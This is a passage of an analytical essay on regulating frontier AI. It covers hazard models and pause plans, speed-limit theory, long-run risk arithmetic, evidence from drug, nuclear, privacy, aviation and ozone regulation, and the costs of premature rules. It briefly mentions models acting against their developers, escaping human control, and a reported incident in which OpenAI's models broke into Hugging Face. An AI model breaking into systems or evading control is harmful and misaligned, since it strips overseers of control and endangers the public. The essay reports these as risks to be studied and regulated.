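The deadline is there because a rival could otherwise take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely.

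Gan's model starts when AI can do all of a company's programming and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and, as in Gan's race model, carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A company at full speed devotes half its computing power to research that makes models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

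The hazard has two sources. Operating a model is dangerous because every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Advancing to a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both dangers, for the current model and for every later one:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × exp(−*S*).

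Here *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress, *v* is the units of progress per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term exp(−*S*) means 2.718 raised to the power −*S*, so adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

Hazards add up over time. If the total is *H*, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). Suppose a stretch of progress takes ten months, operating the models adds 0.01 each month, and the progress itself adds 0.1. The total is 0.2, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, the progress still adds 0.1, but operating the models for twenty months adds 0.2. The total is then 0.3, which means a 26 percent chance, before counting any extra safety research.

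In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed starts at about 0.5 percent a month, and three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months.

### The least that safety research must achieve

Gan's cap is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At 2.82 a month, the expected wait for a catastrophe would be about 11 days. This hazard is about 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the cap before the final model is ready.

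With its usual 5 percent of computing power, safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent each month. Giving it all the computing power, 20 times as much, would make it only 2.7 times as fast because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Each halving of the hazard would then take 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings would take 17.2 months (using unrounded figures).

The time available is 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. So there is enough time if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is half as productive, the halvings take more than 34 months, and no rule of any kind can keep both promises. The break-even point is

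17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57,

so safety productivity must be at least 0.57 of the assumed value. If the deadline allowed only six months of delay, the requirement would rise to 0.72.

Someone who finds a 75 percent risk far too pessimistic can still use this calculation, as long as the cap shrinks with the risk. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, Gan's matching cap would be 0.37 percent a month, and safety productivity would still have to be at least 0.57 times the assumed value.

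But the assumed value is again inferred from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan calls the scenario's numbers "judgments, not estimates". Nobody knows whether the true value is more than 0.57 times the assumed one, or even more than a tenth of it.

### A plan that keeps both promises

The figure of 0.57 is a minimum, because it assumes no computing power goes to development. Gan therefore proposes a plan meant to work in practice, called learn-then-replay. For 12 months a company uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so the capability research that used to take half of the total now takes an eighth. The company then follows its original development path exactly a year late and uses the other seven eighths for more safety research.

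This plan meets both guarantees if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times that value, nobody has found a plan that meets both or shown that none exists. The plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe at 0.69 times the assumed value and a 2 percent risk at the assumed value. Racing at full speed leaves a 75 percent risk at the assumed value, and a higher one if safety productivity is lower.

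Under the plan, customers would get no AI services for the first 30 months. Over five years, they would lose only 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received, because services are growing so fast that most of their value comes in the later years.

Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months under any rule. That is hard to believe when companies have had no customers for two and a half years, unless a government pays for the chips. If computing power stopped growing, repeating the original path would again take half of the available computing power, leaving less for safety research.

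If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, a much less demanding version would be enough. The company would spend seven and a half months only on safety research, then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. Customers would lose 4 percent of five-year services and about half of two-year services, and the risk of catastrophe would be 8 percent. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable even if it didn't improve the research.

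The plan also relies on early safety knowledge staying useful. If half of it became obsolete by the time the final model arrived, the plan would need slightly higher productivity than it assumes. Bostrom has a similar doubt, so he prefers pausing late, when researchers can study a more capable system. But a company that waits too long will exceed Gan's cap on the hazard before its pause begins. At full speed, this happens after about 13 months.

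### What a cap does not promise

Capping the hazard in each month does not guarantee a low total risk. Three companies that stayed exactly at Gan's cap for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent risk of racing at full speed. The low figures for learn-then-replay come from the safety research, which keeps the hazard far below the cap for most of the period.

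Gan also simulates a company that does much less, slowing down only enough to stay within the cap and moving the computing power this frees into safety research. At the assumed productivity, the risk is then 65 percent. The same cap can therefore leave a risk of 2 percent or 65 percent, depending on how companies comply.

Other rules fix how companies use their computing power, and the hazard ends up wherever it ends up. Gan compares several of them with the cap, setting all but one so that they cause a year's delay at the assumed productivity:

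| Rule | Risk at the assumed productivity | Risk at a quarter of it | Longest delay at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | None |
| More safety research, taken from customers' share | 46% | 68% | None |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16% | 60% | 12 months |
| A pause used for safety research | 20% | 55% | 12 months |
| Only older models for AI research | 68% | 87% | 12 months |
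| A cap, with companies slowing just enough | 65% | 95% | 52 months |

With weak safety research, a cap of this kind misses the deadline by more than three years and makes a catastrophe more likely, because a lower hazard can add up to a higher total risk if it lasts much longer. This result assumes that racing still carries a 75 percent risk. If weaker research also makes racing more dangerous, the cap can still reduce the risk. For example, if safety research were half as productive as assumed, racing would carry a 94 percent risk and the cap would lower it to 88 percent, but the delay would be almost 33 months.

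The AI Futures Project could fairly reply that Gan's cap leaves out a cap's main attraction, which is that companies could meet it by using safer designs, monitoring more closely or withdrawing a dangerous model. Each would lower the hazard without a long delay. Still, a law with a monthly cap would be stronger if it also limited the total risk over the whole period.

Taking computing power from customers for safety research is the least ambitious rule in the table, but within the model it is guaranteed not to raise the risk of catastrophe. It delays nothing, and if the research achieves nothing, the risk stays the same. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that a version of this rule that does more of the research early would cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if racing is less dangerous than the AI Futures Project thinks. Customers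 would lose about two months' worth of services. The guarantee fails if safety research also makes models more capable, which it often does.

### The case for a speed limit

Gan's regulator doesn't know how well safety research works. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, studies a regulator who doesn't know what companies will discover about a technology's dangers. It shows that a company's gradually growing confidence can be a trap.

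Suppose a company will keep developing a technology as long as it is at least 80 percent sure that it is safe, while society would want 95 percent. Each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, but never 95 percent sure. Its confidence always stays above 80 percent, so it keeps going, even though society would have stopped at once. In the model, a tax on development may not prevent this, and the resulting harm has no upper bound. The best protection against the worst case is a hard limit on how far the company may go, with no extra tax on development below it. The company can still slow down or stop in response to bad news, but it can't pass the limit, however good the news is.

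A fixed limit would eventually hold back a safe technology, so Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add time to the model. People can learn about a technology by developing it further or by waiting, and what they learn may change how fast they want to develop it. The best rule in this model is an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps how much a company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns.

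To set the limit, the regulator works out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology and had only its own information, then forbids the company to go faster. The company may go slower, and this can only help. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, so anything alarming enough to slow it down would also have worried society. The outcome is therefore at least as good as if the regulator had been in control. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing extra.

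Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the number of technology levels is finite, this is the only rule that has the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon. That matters because companies may race ahead or hold back if they expect the rule to change in response to what they do.

The result guarantees an average outcome, not a level of risk. The technology in the model is either good or bad, and the company and regulator start with the same estimate of how likely each is. A regulator who starts 99 percent sure that AI is safe will set a generous limit, and the theorem offers no protection if that estimate is badly wrong. The model also has only one company, no foreign rival, and a limit that the company cannot break.

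The result also doesn't show that governments should slow AI down today. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. If a government has already decided to restrain companies, their result is a good reason to choose a speed limit over a tax.

### Adding up the hazard over centuries

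Gan's promises cover only 30 months. A constant risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 26 percent over 30 months and 70 percent over ten years. The AI Futures Project's example cap applies to each company separately, so if three companies were each at the cap, their combined risk would be about 60 percent over 30 months and 97 percent over ten years.

If the hazard falls fast enough, the total risk stops growing. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a month and falls smoothly by half every year. All the future hazards together then add up to

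*H* = 0.01 × 12 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.173,

which means a risk of about 16 percent, however long the world lasts. If the hazard stayed level during each year and halved only at the end of it, the total would be about 21 percent.

It isn't enough for the hazard to keep falling, because it might fall too slowly or stop falling before it reaches zero:

| Hazard | Risk over 30 months | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
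|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every month | 26% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% a month at first, halving every year | 13% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| The same, plus 0.1% a year that never goes away | 13% | 17% | 24% | 69% |
| 12% in the first year, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 18% | 30% | 46% | 59% |

The cases in the second and third rows would look nearly the same for the first ten years, but over a thousand years one risk is more than four times the other. A rule could therefore seem equally successful in both cases and still leave very different long-run risks.

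Gan's main results avoid this problem by assuming that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help keep its successors safe. If the danger continues, the total risk is much higher. Under learn-then-replay with safety productivity at 0.69 of the assumed value, the final model still has an operating hazard of about 2.5 percent per month when the 30 months end. If safety research then returned to its usual share of computing power, that hazard would halve roughly every year, and the total risk by Gan's formulas would be about 39 percent instead of 8 percent. If all computing power stayed in safety research, the total risk would be about 21 percent, but customers would still receive nothing.

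### What a long-run guarantee would need

To guarantee a limit on risk for centuries, a regulator would need a reliable upper limit on the hazard today and strong evidence that the hazard will either keep falling quickly towards zero or end at some point. Both would have to hold for every developer in the world, including secret projects and those in countries that have signed no agreement, because one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others obeyed the rules.

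Nobody has the evidence that Gan's guarantees require. A few decades without a catastrophe could not show that the hazard is low enough, and assessors have no other reliable way to estimate it. Researchers can measure whether a safety method reduces deception or other bad behaviour in today's models. They can't yet tell how much that lowers the chance of losing control of a much stronger model, so they cannot rule out that safety productivity is too low for the guarantees to hold. Even a perfect measurement on today's models would not show whether the method will work on later ones.

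A regulator today can offer only a conditional promise. Gan's, for example, is that the hazard will stay below the cap for 30 months if safety research is at least as productive as assumed, its results stay useful, computing power keeps growing and everyone complies. Such a promise is still useful because it shows which conditions researchers should test first. A promise about the next hundred years would also depend on something no test can establish in advance, which is that future governments will keep enforcing the rule until the century or the danger ends, even if they no longer believe in it.

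## What past regulation has measurably done

Drug makers, airlines and power companies have worked under binding safety rules for decades, so researchers have had time to study the rules' effects. Most disagreements about the researchers' findings are about how they estimated what would have happened without the rules.

### Drug approval after 1962

Before 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962, Congress also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over tests on people and removed the agency's deadline for a decision.

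Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, fitted a formula to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the entire drop to the 1962 drug law.

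Peltzman also estimated the value of the main benefit Congress had wanted, which was to stop patients from wasting money on drugs that didn't work as advertised. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have faded as doctors gained experience with them, and it should have faded less under the new law. He estimated that the useful drugs patients never got were worth far more than the waste avoided, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. This figure excludes any injuries the law prevented, which he covered in a separate work.

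Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas argue in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's method counts everything his formula fails to explain as an effect of the law. Other causes could have contributed. Researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries, and companies and doctors had just seen thalidomide, a sedative, cause severe birth defects in Europe. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that the thalidomide disaster would have made companies and doctors more cautious even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years".

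Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison because it did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the United States would have matched Britain's decline without the US law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. Their fuller analysis estimates that the law multiplied this cost by 1.8 to 2.3. This is probably an underestimate, because Britain also tightened its safety rules in 1963 and many British companies had to meet American standards to sell in the United States.

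So the 1962 law did harm, though less than Peltzman thought. Its benefits are harder to measure. Greene and Podolsky (2012) credit the law with laying the basis for the phased clinical trials that medicine still relies on, a benefit that researchers could hardly have measured from 1960s data.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees in return for faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe cost no more than about 56,000.

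One of those drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. Reports to the FDA from doctors, patients and companies suggested that it killed 1,349 people, but for some kinds of drug, such reporting systems miss about 94 percent of harmful reactions. David Graham and colleagues instead studied the medical records of patients in California, and their 2005 estimates imply about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths nationwide. At 16 years of life lost per death, even the lower figure amounts to twice as many years as the largest estimate of what faster approval saved. An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimates as the product of a mathematical model. Nobody knows whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx.

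Caution can also look very costly in a rare event such as a pandemic. The economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

### Nuclear power

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed eight of its seventeen nuclear reactors within months and decided to phase out the rest. The closures were unrelated to changes in the costs or performance of German power plants, which makes their effects easier to isolate.

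*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses a machine-learning model trained on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and the paper estimates the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* takes its figure from this early version. The published version, Jarvis (2022), under the same title, lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the figure of 1,100 deaths needs similar caution.

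Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, acknowledges that the benefits of closing reactors, mainly a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, are hard to quantify. But a rough estimate of the safety benefit is possible. The world has had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, closing eight reactors avoids a 0.08 percent chance of such an accident each year. For safety alone to justify a yearly cost of €3 billion to €8 billion, one accident would have to do about €4 trillion to €10 trillion of damage, compared with Germany's annual output of a little over €4 trillion.

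Germany's reactors may have been safer or more dangerous than average, but the calculation gives a sense of scale. It is possible because reactors, unlike frontier AI, have a long operating record that includes some disasters.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) reach a much larger estimate in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, which compares nuclear construction around the world before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Construction slowed abruptly after the disaster, mostly in democracies. If the earlier trend had continued, the world would have 389 more nuclear plants, according to a passage quoted in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the air pollution those plants would have prevented shortened lives by a total of 318 million years.

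Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take this number literally, because it assumes that a building boom would have lasted another 38 years. Regulation was also only one cause of the slowdown. Regulators often raised costs by changing the requirements for plants already under construction, but voters were also frightened, and fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians. Meltdowns are so rare that Makarin and colleagues could not measure the safety benefit, but they did find that the slowdown made accidents more likely in one way. With few new plants to replace them, old reactors, which have more accidents, kept running past their planned retirement dates.

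In both cases, much of the harm came from what people used instead of nuclear power. A rule that stopped American companies from building advanced AI could similarly do harm if customers turned to less careful developers abroad.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

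Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell by almost as large a percentage, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce the value people get from apps by about a third.

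The study has no unaffected apps to compare against, because the law covers any developer in the world who handles Europeans' data. New apps also became rarer in Apple's store, so Google's policies probably don't explain the decline in new apps. But the Apple data cover only new apps, so they can't rule out that existing apps disappeared because Google removed them. The number of new apps had also begun to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for it or because the market was cooling anyway.

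A survey of 650 German developers provides better evidence that the law affected decisions. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

Apps became less intrusive after the law, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on the extra privacy, so their results don't show whether the law did more harm than good.

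Research on investment has a clearer comparison group. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States, and found that investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. Some of the money may have moved to America, in which case the gap would overstate how much the law reduced total investment.

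### Aviation and the ozone layer

Flying has become far safer under regulation. Arnold Barnett of MIT and colleagues estimate that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

It is hard to say how much of this the rules achieved. Engines, navigation and pilot training all improved, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. But rules required some of the improvements, such as the equipment American airliners have had to carry since the 1970s to warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and reporting gives them some protection from penalties.

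Aviation regulators sometimes fail too. The FAA let Boeing do much of the safety assessment for its 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Authorities around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash. The American grounding lasted 20 months while Boeing corrected the design.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 international treaty, is probably the best example of a rule that prevented a global disaster. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Production of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers has since fallen by about 99 percent, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

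Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no countries outside it to compare with. Scientists instead used atmospheric models to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. A group led by Paul Newman of NASA calculated in 2009 that two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

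The chemistry behind these figures is well established, but the assumption about human behavior is less certain. Newman's group assumed that CFC production would have kept growing by 3 percent a year, or about tenfold between 1987 and 2065. People would probably have cut back as the damage became obvious, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so a late response would still have left a great deal of harm.

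Scientists could also measure the air to check whether countries were complying. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Measuring the air would not reveal a secret AI training run in this way.

### Why costs are easier to count

| Rule or change | Costs measured | Benefits measured | Period | Comparison |
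|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law of 1962 | Fewer new drugs, dearer research | Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | 1948–74 | Earlier trends and Britain |
| German nuclear closures | Air pollution, dearer electricity | None directly | 2010–19 | A model of the same power plants |
| Slowdown in nuclear building | Air pollution, older reactors | None | 38 years | The trend before Chernobyl |
| EU data protection law | Fewer apps, less investment | Less intrusive apps, with no value attached | 2016–19 | None for apps, American companies for investment |
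| Aviation safety rules | None in the accident record | Fewer deaths, from all causes combined | Since 1968 | None |
| Montreal Protocol | None in the atmospheric models | Ozone saved, cancers prevented | Since 1987, with forecasts to 2100 | Models of the atmosphere |

In most of these cases, researchers measured the losses from regulation more fully than the benefits. This is partly because prevented injuries usually leave nothing to count, while a lost product often leaves evidence, such as an app disappearing from a store or a drug going on sale in Britain but not in America.

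Thalidomide is an exception because Americans could see what their regulator had prevented. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the *old* law, while doctors in Europe prescribed it widely and thousands of babies there were born with birth defects. If every country had refused the drug, people would have seen the refusals as needless delays to a promising sedative, and an economist might have counted them as a cost. The benefit of a worldwide AI rule that prevented a catastrophe would be just as hard to see.

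Supporters of regulation sometimes rely on weak evidence as well. To counter the fear that regulation would cripple the AI industry, Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that an industry can survive regulation, but not how many restaurants the rules kept from opening or how many people they saved from food poisoning.

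### Technologies that countries gave up

People have held back powerful technologies more often than many assume. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. A treaty helped end the weather warfare programmes of the Vietnam era. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

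Some of this restraint did not last. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in 1994, restarted it about eight years later and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States gave up on a nuclear-powered cruise missile in the 1960s, but Russia has since built and tested one. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years, but the country rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines, but military funding for AI later resumed at a much higher level.

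Nobody can calculate from such examples how often restraint fails. Researchers looking for restraint find the cases where it happened, and may miss ideas that governments dropped too early for anyone to remember. It is also often unclear whether a government held back because it feared the technology or doubted it would work. Few of these decisions were regulation, and many resulted from cost, bureaucratic infighting or a lack of interest.

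Still, restraint seems to have lasted best when a technology had few uses and even the first would take long, expensive development. A bomb that could destroy a continent, for example, had no commercial use. AI companies can sell each improvement as soon as they make it, so a halt to AI development would probably be harder to maintain than most of these past restraints.

### AI rules so far

The main laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their lasting effects. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months ago. California's first official summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, but there will be no earlier official count to compare it with because the state did not require such reports before 2026.

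The break-ins of July 2026 also make it harder to isolate the laws' effects, as thalidomide did for the drug law of 1962. Kahn reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced closer monitoring. If companies have become more careful since January, fear of another such incident could explain the change just as well as the law does.

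An older and narrower AI law provides some evidence about compliance. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits of those tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Outsiders could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or had decided that it did not apply to them, since it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision. Laws on frontier AI may avoid some of this problem because they apply to a handful of well-known companies.

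European privacy and competition laws have delayed some AI products. Google's chatbot Bard reached the European Union in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch, because Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed EU competition law for the delay. The AI Act caused neither delay. These cases show that rules can change when companies release products, but not whether the delays made anyone safer.

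Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 while the rest of Europe still had access, which created something closer to an experiment. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In an early version of their study, which covered about 8,000 programmers, the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Many Italians also seem to have found ways around the block. In a later version, which covered 36,000 programmers, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The researchers had trouble establishing the ban's effects over even a few weeks, although it was sudden and they had a good comparison group.

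The next such study may come from an American restriction. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that Britain is now assessing what losing access to the best American models would cost its economy. That review covers economic and security losses, so it too would provide little evidence on whether restricting a model prevents harm.

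### When these cases carry over to AI

Aviation regulators could improve their rules because crashes were frequent enough to learn from, killed hundreds of people at most, and usually had causes that investigators could find. Many harms from AI are also limited and frequent enough to study. If a law required chatbots to handle medical questions more carefully, researchers could compare injuries in states with and without the law, as they did for seat belt laws. They can't learn this way from a permanent loss of human control, which would have to be prevented the first time.

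Fast feedback also helps regulators. Five months after the first 737 MAX crash, they knew enough to ground the plane. CFCs did damage much more slowly, but chemists understood the process well enough to warn governments in time. AI researchers have no comparably reliable theory of when a model will escape human control, so theory can't make up for slow or missing feedback.

Regulators also need the technology to stay the same long enough for them to apply what they have learned. Boeing first flew a 737 in 1967, and airlines still fly its descendants, so a lesson from one crash can protect passengers for decades. By the late 1960s, the FDA was taking about 27 months to approve a new drug, but the drug didn't change during the review. AI companies replace their best models several times in 27 months. Rules about a company's safety practices may therefore stay useful longer than detailed technical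 standards for its models.

The evidence on economic costs probably carries over to AI better than the evidence on benefits, because the costs appear quickly and don't depend on a rare disaster. Janßen and colleagues could count missing apps within a year and a half of the data protection law. The first good studies of AI laws will probably count late releases and companies that never started. Lawmakers may then see figures that make a law look like a failure long before anyone can tell whether it prevented a disaster.

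## Rules made too early

Some laws really do fail, and critics of AI regulation often say this is because lawmakers acted before they understood the technology.

### What makes a rule premature

A rule is *premature* if lawmakers set it before they know the facts it depends on, and waiting would have produced a better rule. Buying school shoes in June for a child who starts in September is premature, because the parent will know the child's size by then. Buying a coat in November without knowing how cold the winter will be is not premature, because anyone who waits to find out will spend the winter cold.

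A rule made while facts are missing is premature only if those facts will arrive soon enough to be useful and will improve the rule enough to outweigh any harm done during the wait.

A rule's strictness doesn't determine whether it was made too early. The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs almost entirely, but it was well timed because chemists already understood how CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Even a mild rule can be premature, for example if it makes companies report a number that soon stops being informative. Bad drafting is a separate problem, because lawmakers could have avoided it with what they already knew. For example, waiting would not fix a law that binds only the company adapting an AI model and so lets the original developer cut back on safety.

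### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could have limited cars easily, but few people foresaw smog or traffic jams. By 1960 the problems were obvious, but millions of people lived where they needed a car.

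The early half of the dilemma fits AI well. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will end up like utilities or like Standard Oil. Nor does anyone know whether future models will learn by updating themselves or only by reading longer inputs, and Ball thinks these two possibilities would call for completely different rules. He fears that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early choice makes some later ones harder. For example, rules that discourage freely downloadable models might remove a useful check on a few very powerful companies, though Ball adds that such models might turn out to be a terrible idea.

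The claim that a technology becomes hard to change once it is widely used applies less well to AI. AI companies replace their models several times in two years, so they can change a model's design much faster than a city can move its roads. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and after a catastrophe it is too late to correct the mistake.

The dilemma also assumes that people understand a technology better as it matures, but some of what they learn about AI goes out of date. Waiting to regulate helps only if that knowledge stays accurate long enough for someone to write a law based on it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that for several years, models improved mainly because companies trained them with more computing power. Regulators could track chips and electricity and roughly predict what the next model could do. Those predictions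 became less reliable once companies found other ways to improve their models.

### Bostrom's fourteen misfires

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing the benefits of AI. They fall into seven groups, and only some get worse when the pause comes early:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's cases | Does acting earlier make it worse? |
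|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | Box-ticking replaces real safety work | Yes, if the rule targets the wrong dangers |
| Displacement | Work moves to less careful developers, to the military, or to secret projects that break a treaty | Probably, since fewer governments will have joined |
| Build-up | Chips and methods improve during the pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards | Yes, if the pause lasts longer as a result |
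| Lost trust | A pause seems pointless, or nobody heeds the warnings and nothing happens | Yes |
| Political reaction | Countries compete harder, some activists turn extreme, or the industry sidelines safety researchers | Not clearly |
| Harm during the pause | Recession, and longer exposure to dangers that better AI could reduce | Only if the pause lasts longer |
| Permanence | Officials build a powerful control apparatus, or the pause never ends | Depends on how easily a government can undo it |

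Bostrom gives no data or probabilities for these, so the list is a set of things to check, not an estimate of how often pauses fail. Five of the fourteen could happen without a pause, because they result from calls or campaigns for one. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research, offered as an easier alternative to pausing.

### Effort spent on the wrong problem

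The blogger 1a3orn illustrates wasted effort with a short story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. An engineer on a company's safety team suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. Her manager tells her to fix the model's slightly worse recognition of faces with tattoos and piercings instead, because the regulator won't approve the model until that is done. Congress wrote the rules before researchers invented the technique that worries her.

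How much harm this would do depends on whether companies reassign their safety researchers or hire more people. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and a new law moves 40 of them to paperwork that is a quarter as useful as their previous work. The team then achieves as much as 70 people did before. If the company hires 40 more people for the paperwork instead, the law slightly increases its safety work. Nobody has measured which is more common at AI companies.

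1a3orn tells three other stories. In the first, the regulator denies computing power for a harmless safety experiment but approves large projects by defence contractors, whose applications fit its forms. In the second, a licence requirement for large training runs wipes out open models and makes a few companies enormously powerful. Both could happen just as easily under a law passed ten years later, so they are objections to licensing rather than to acting early. In the third, a frightened United States bans most AI research, and within one to four years other countries that care less about safety have caught up.

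1a3orn calls the stories archetypes and doesn't expect all of them to happen, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to occur if heavy regulation passes. The evidence is mostly analogy. For example, American environmental law has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but cover few similar renewable projects.

### Definitions that age

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers, and most such laws do this by the amount of computing power used in training. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives good reasons for this. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and a high threshold automatically spares small developers.

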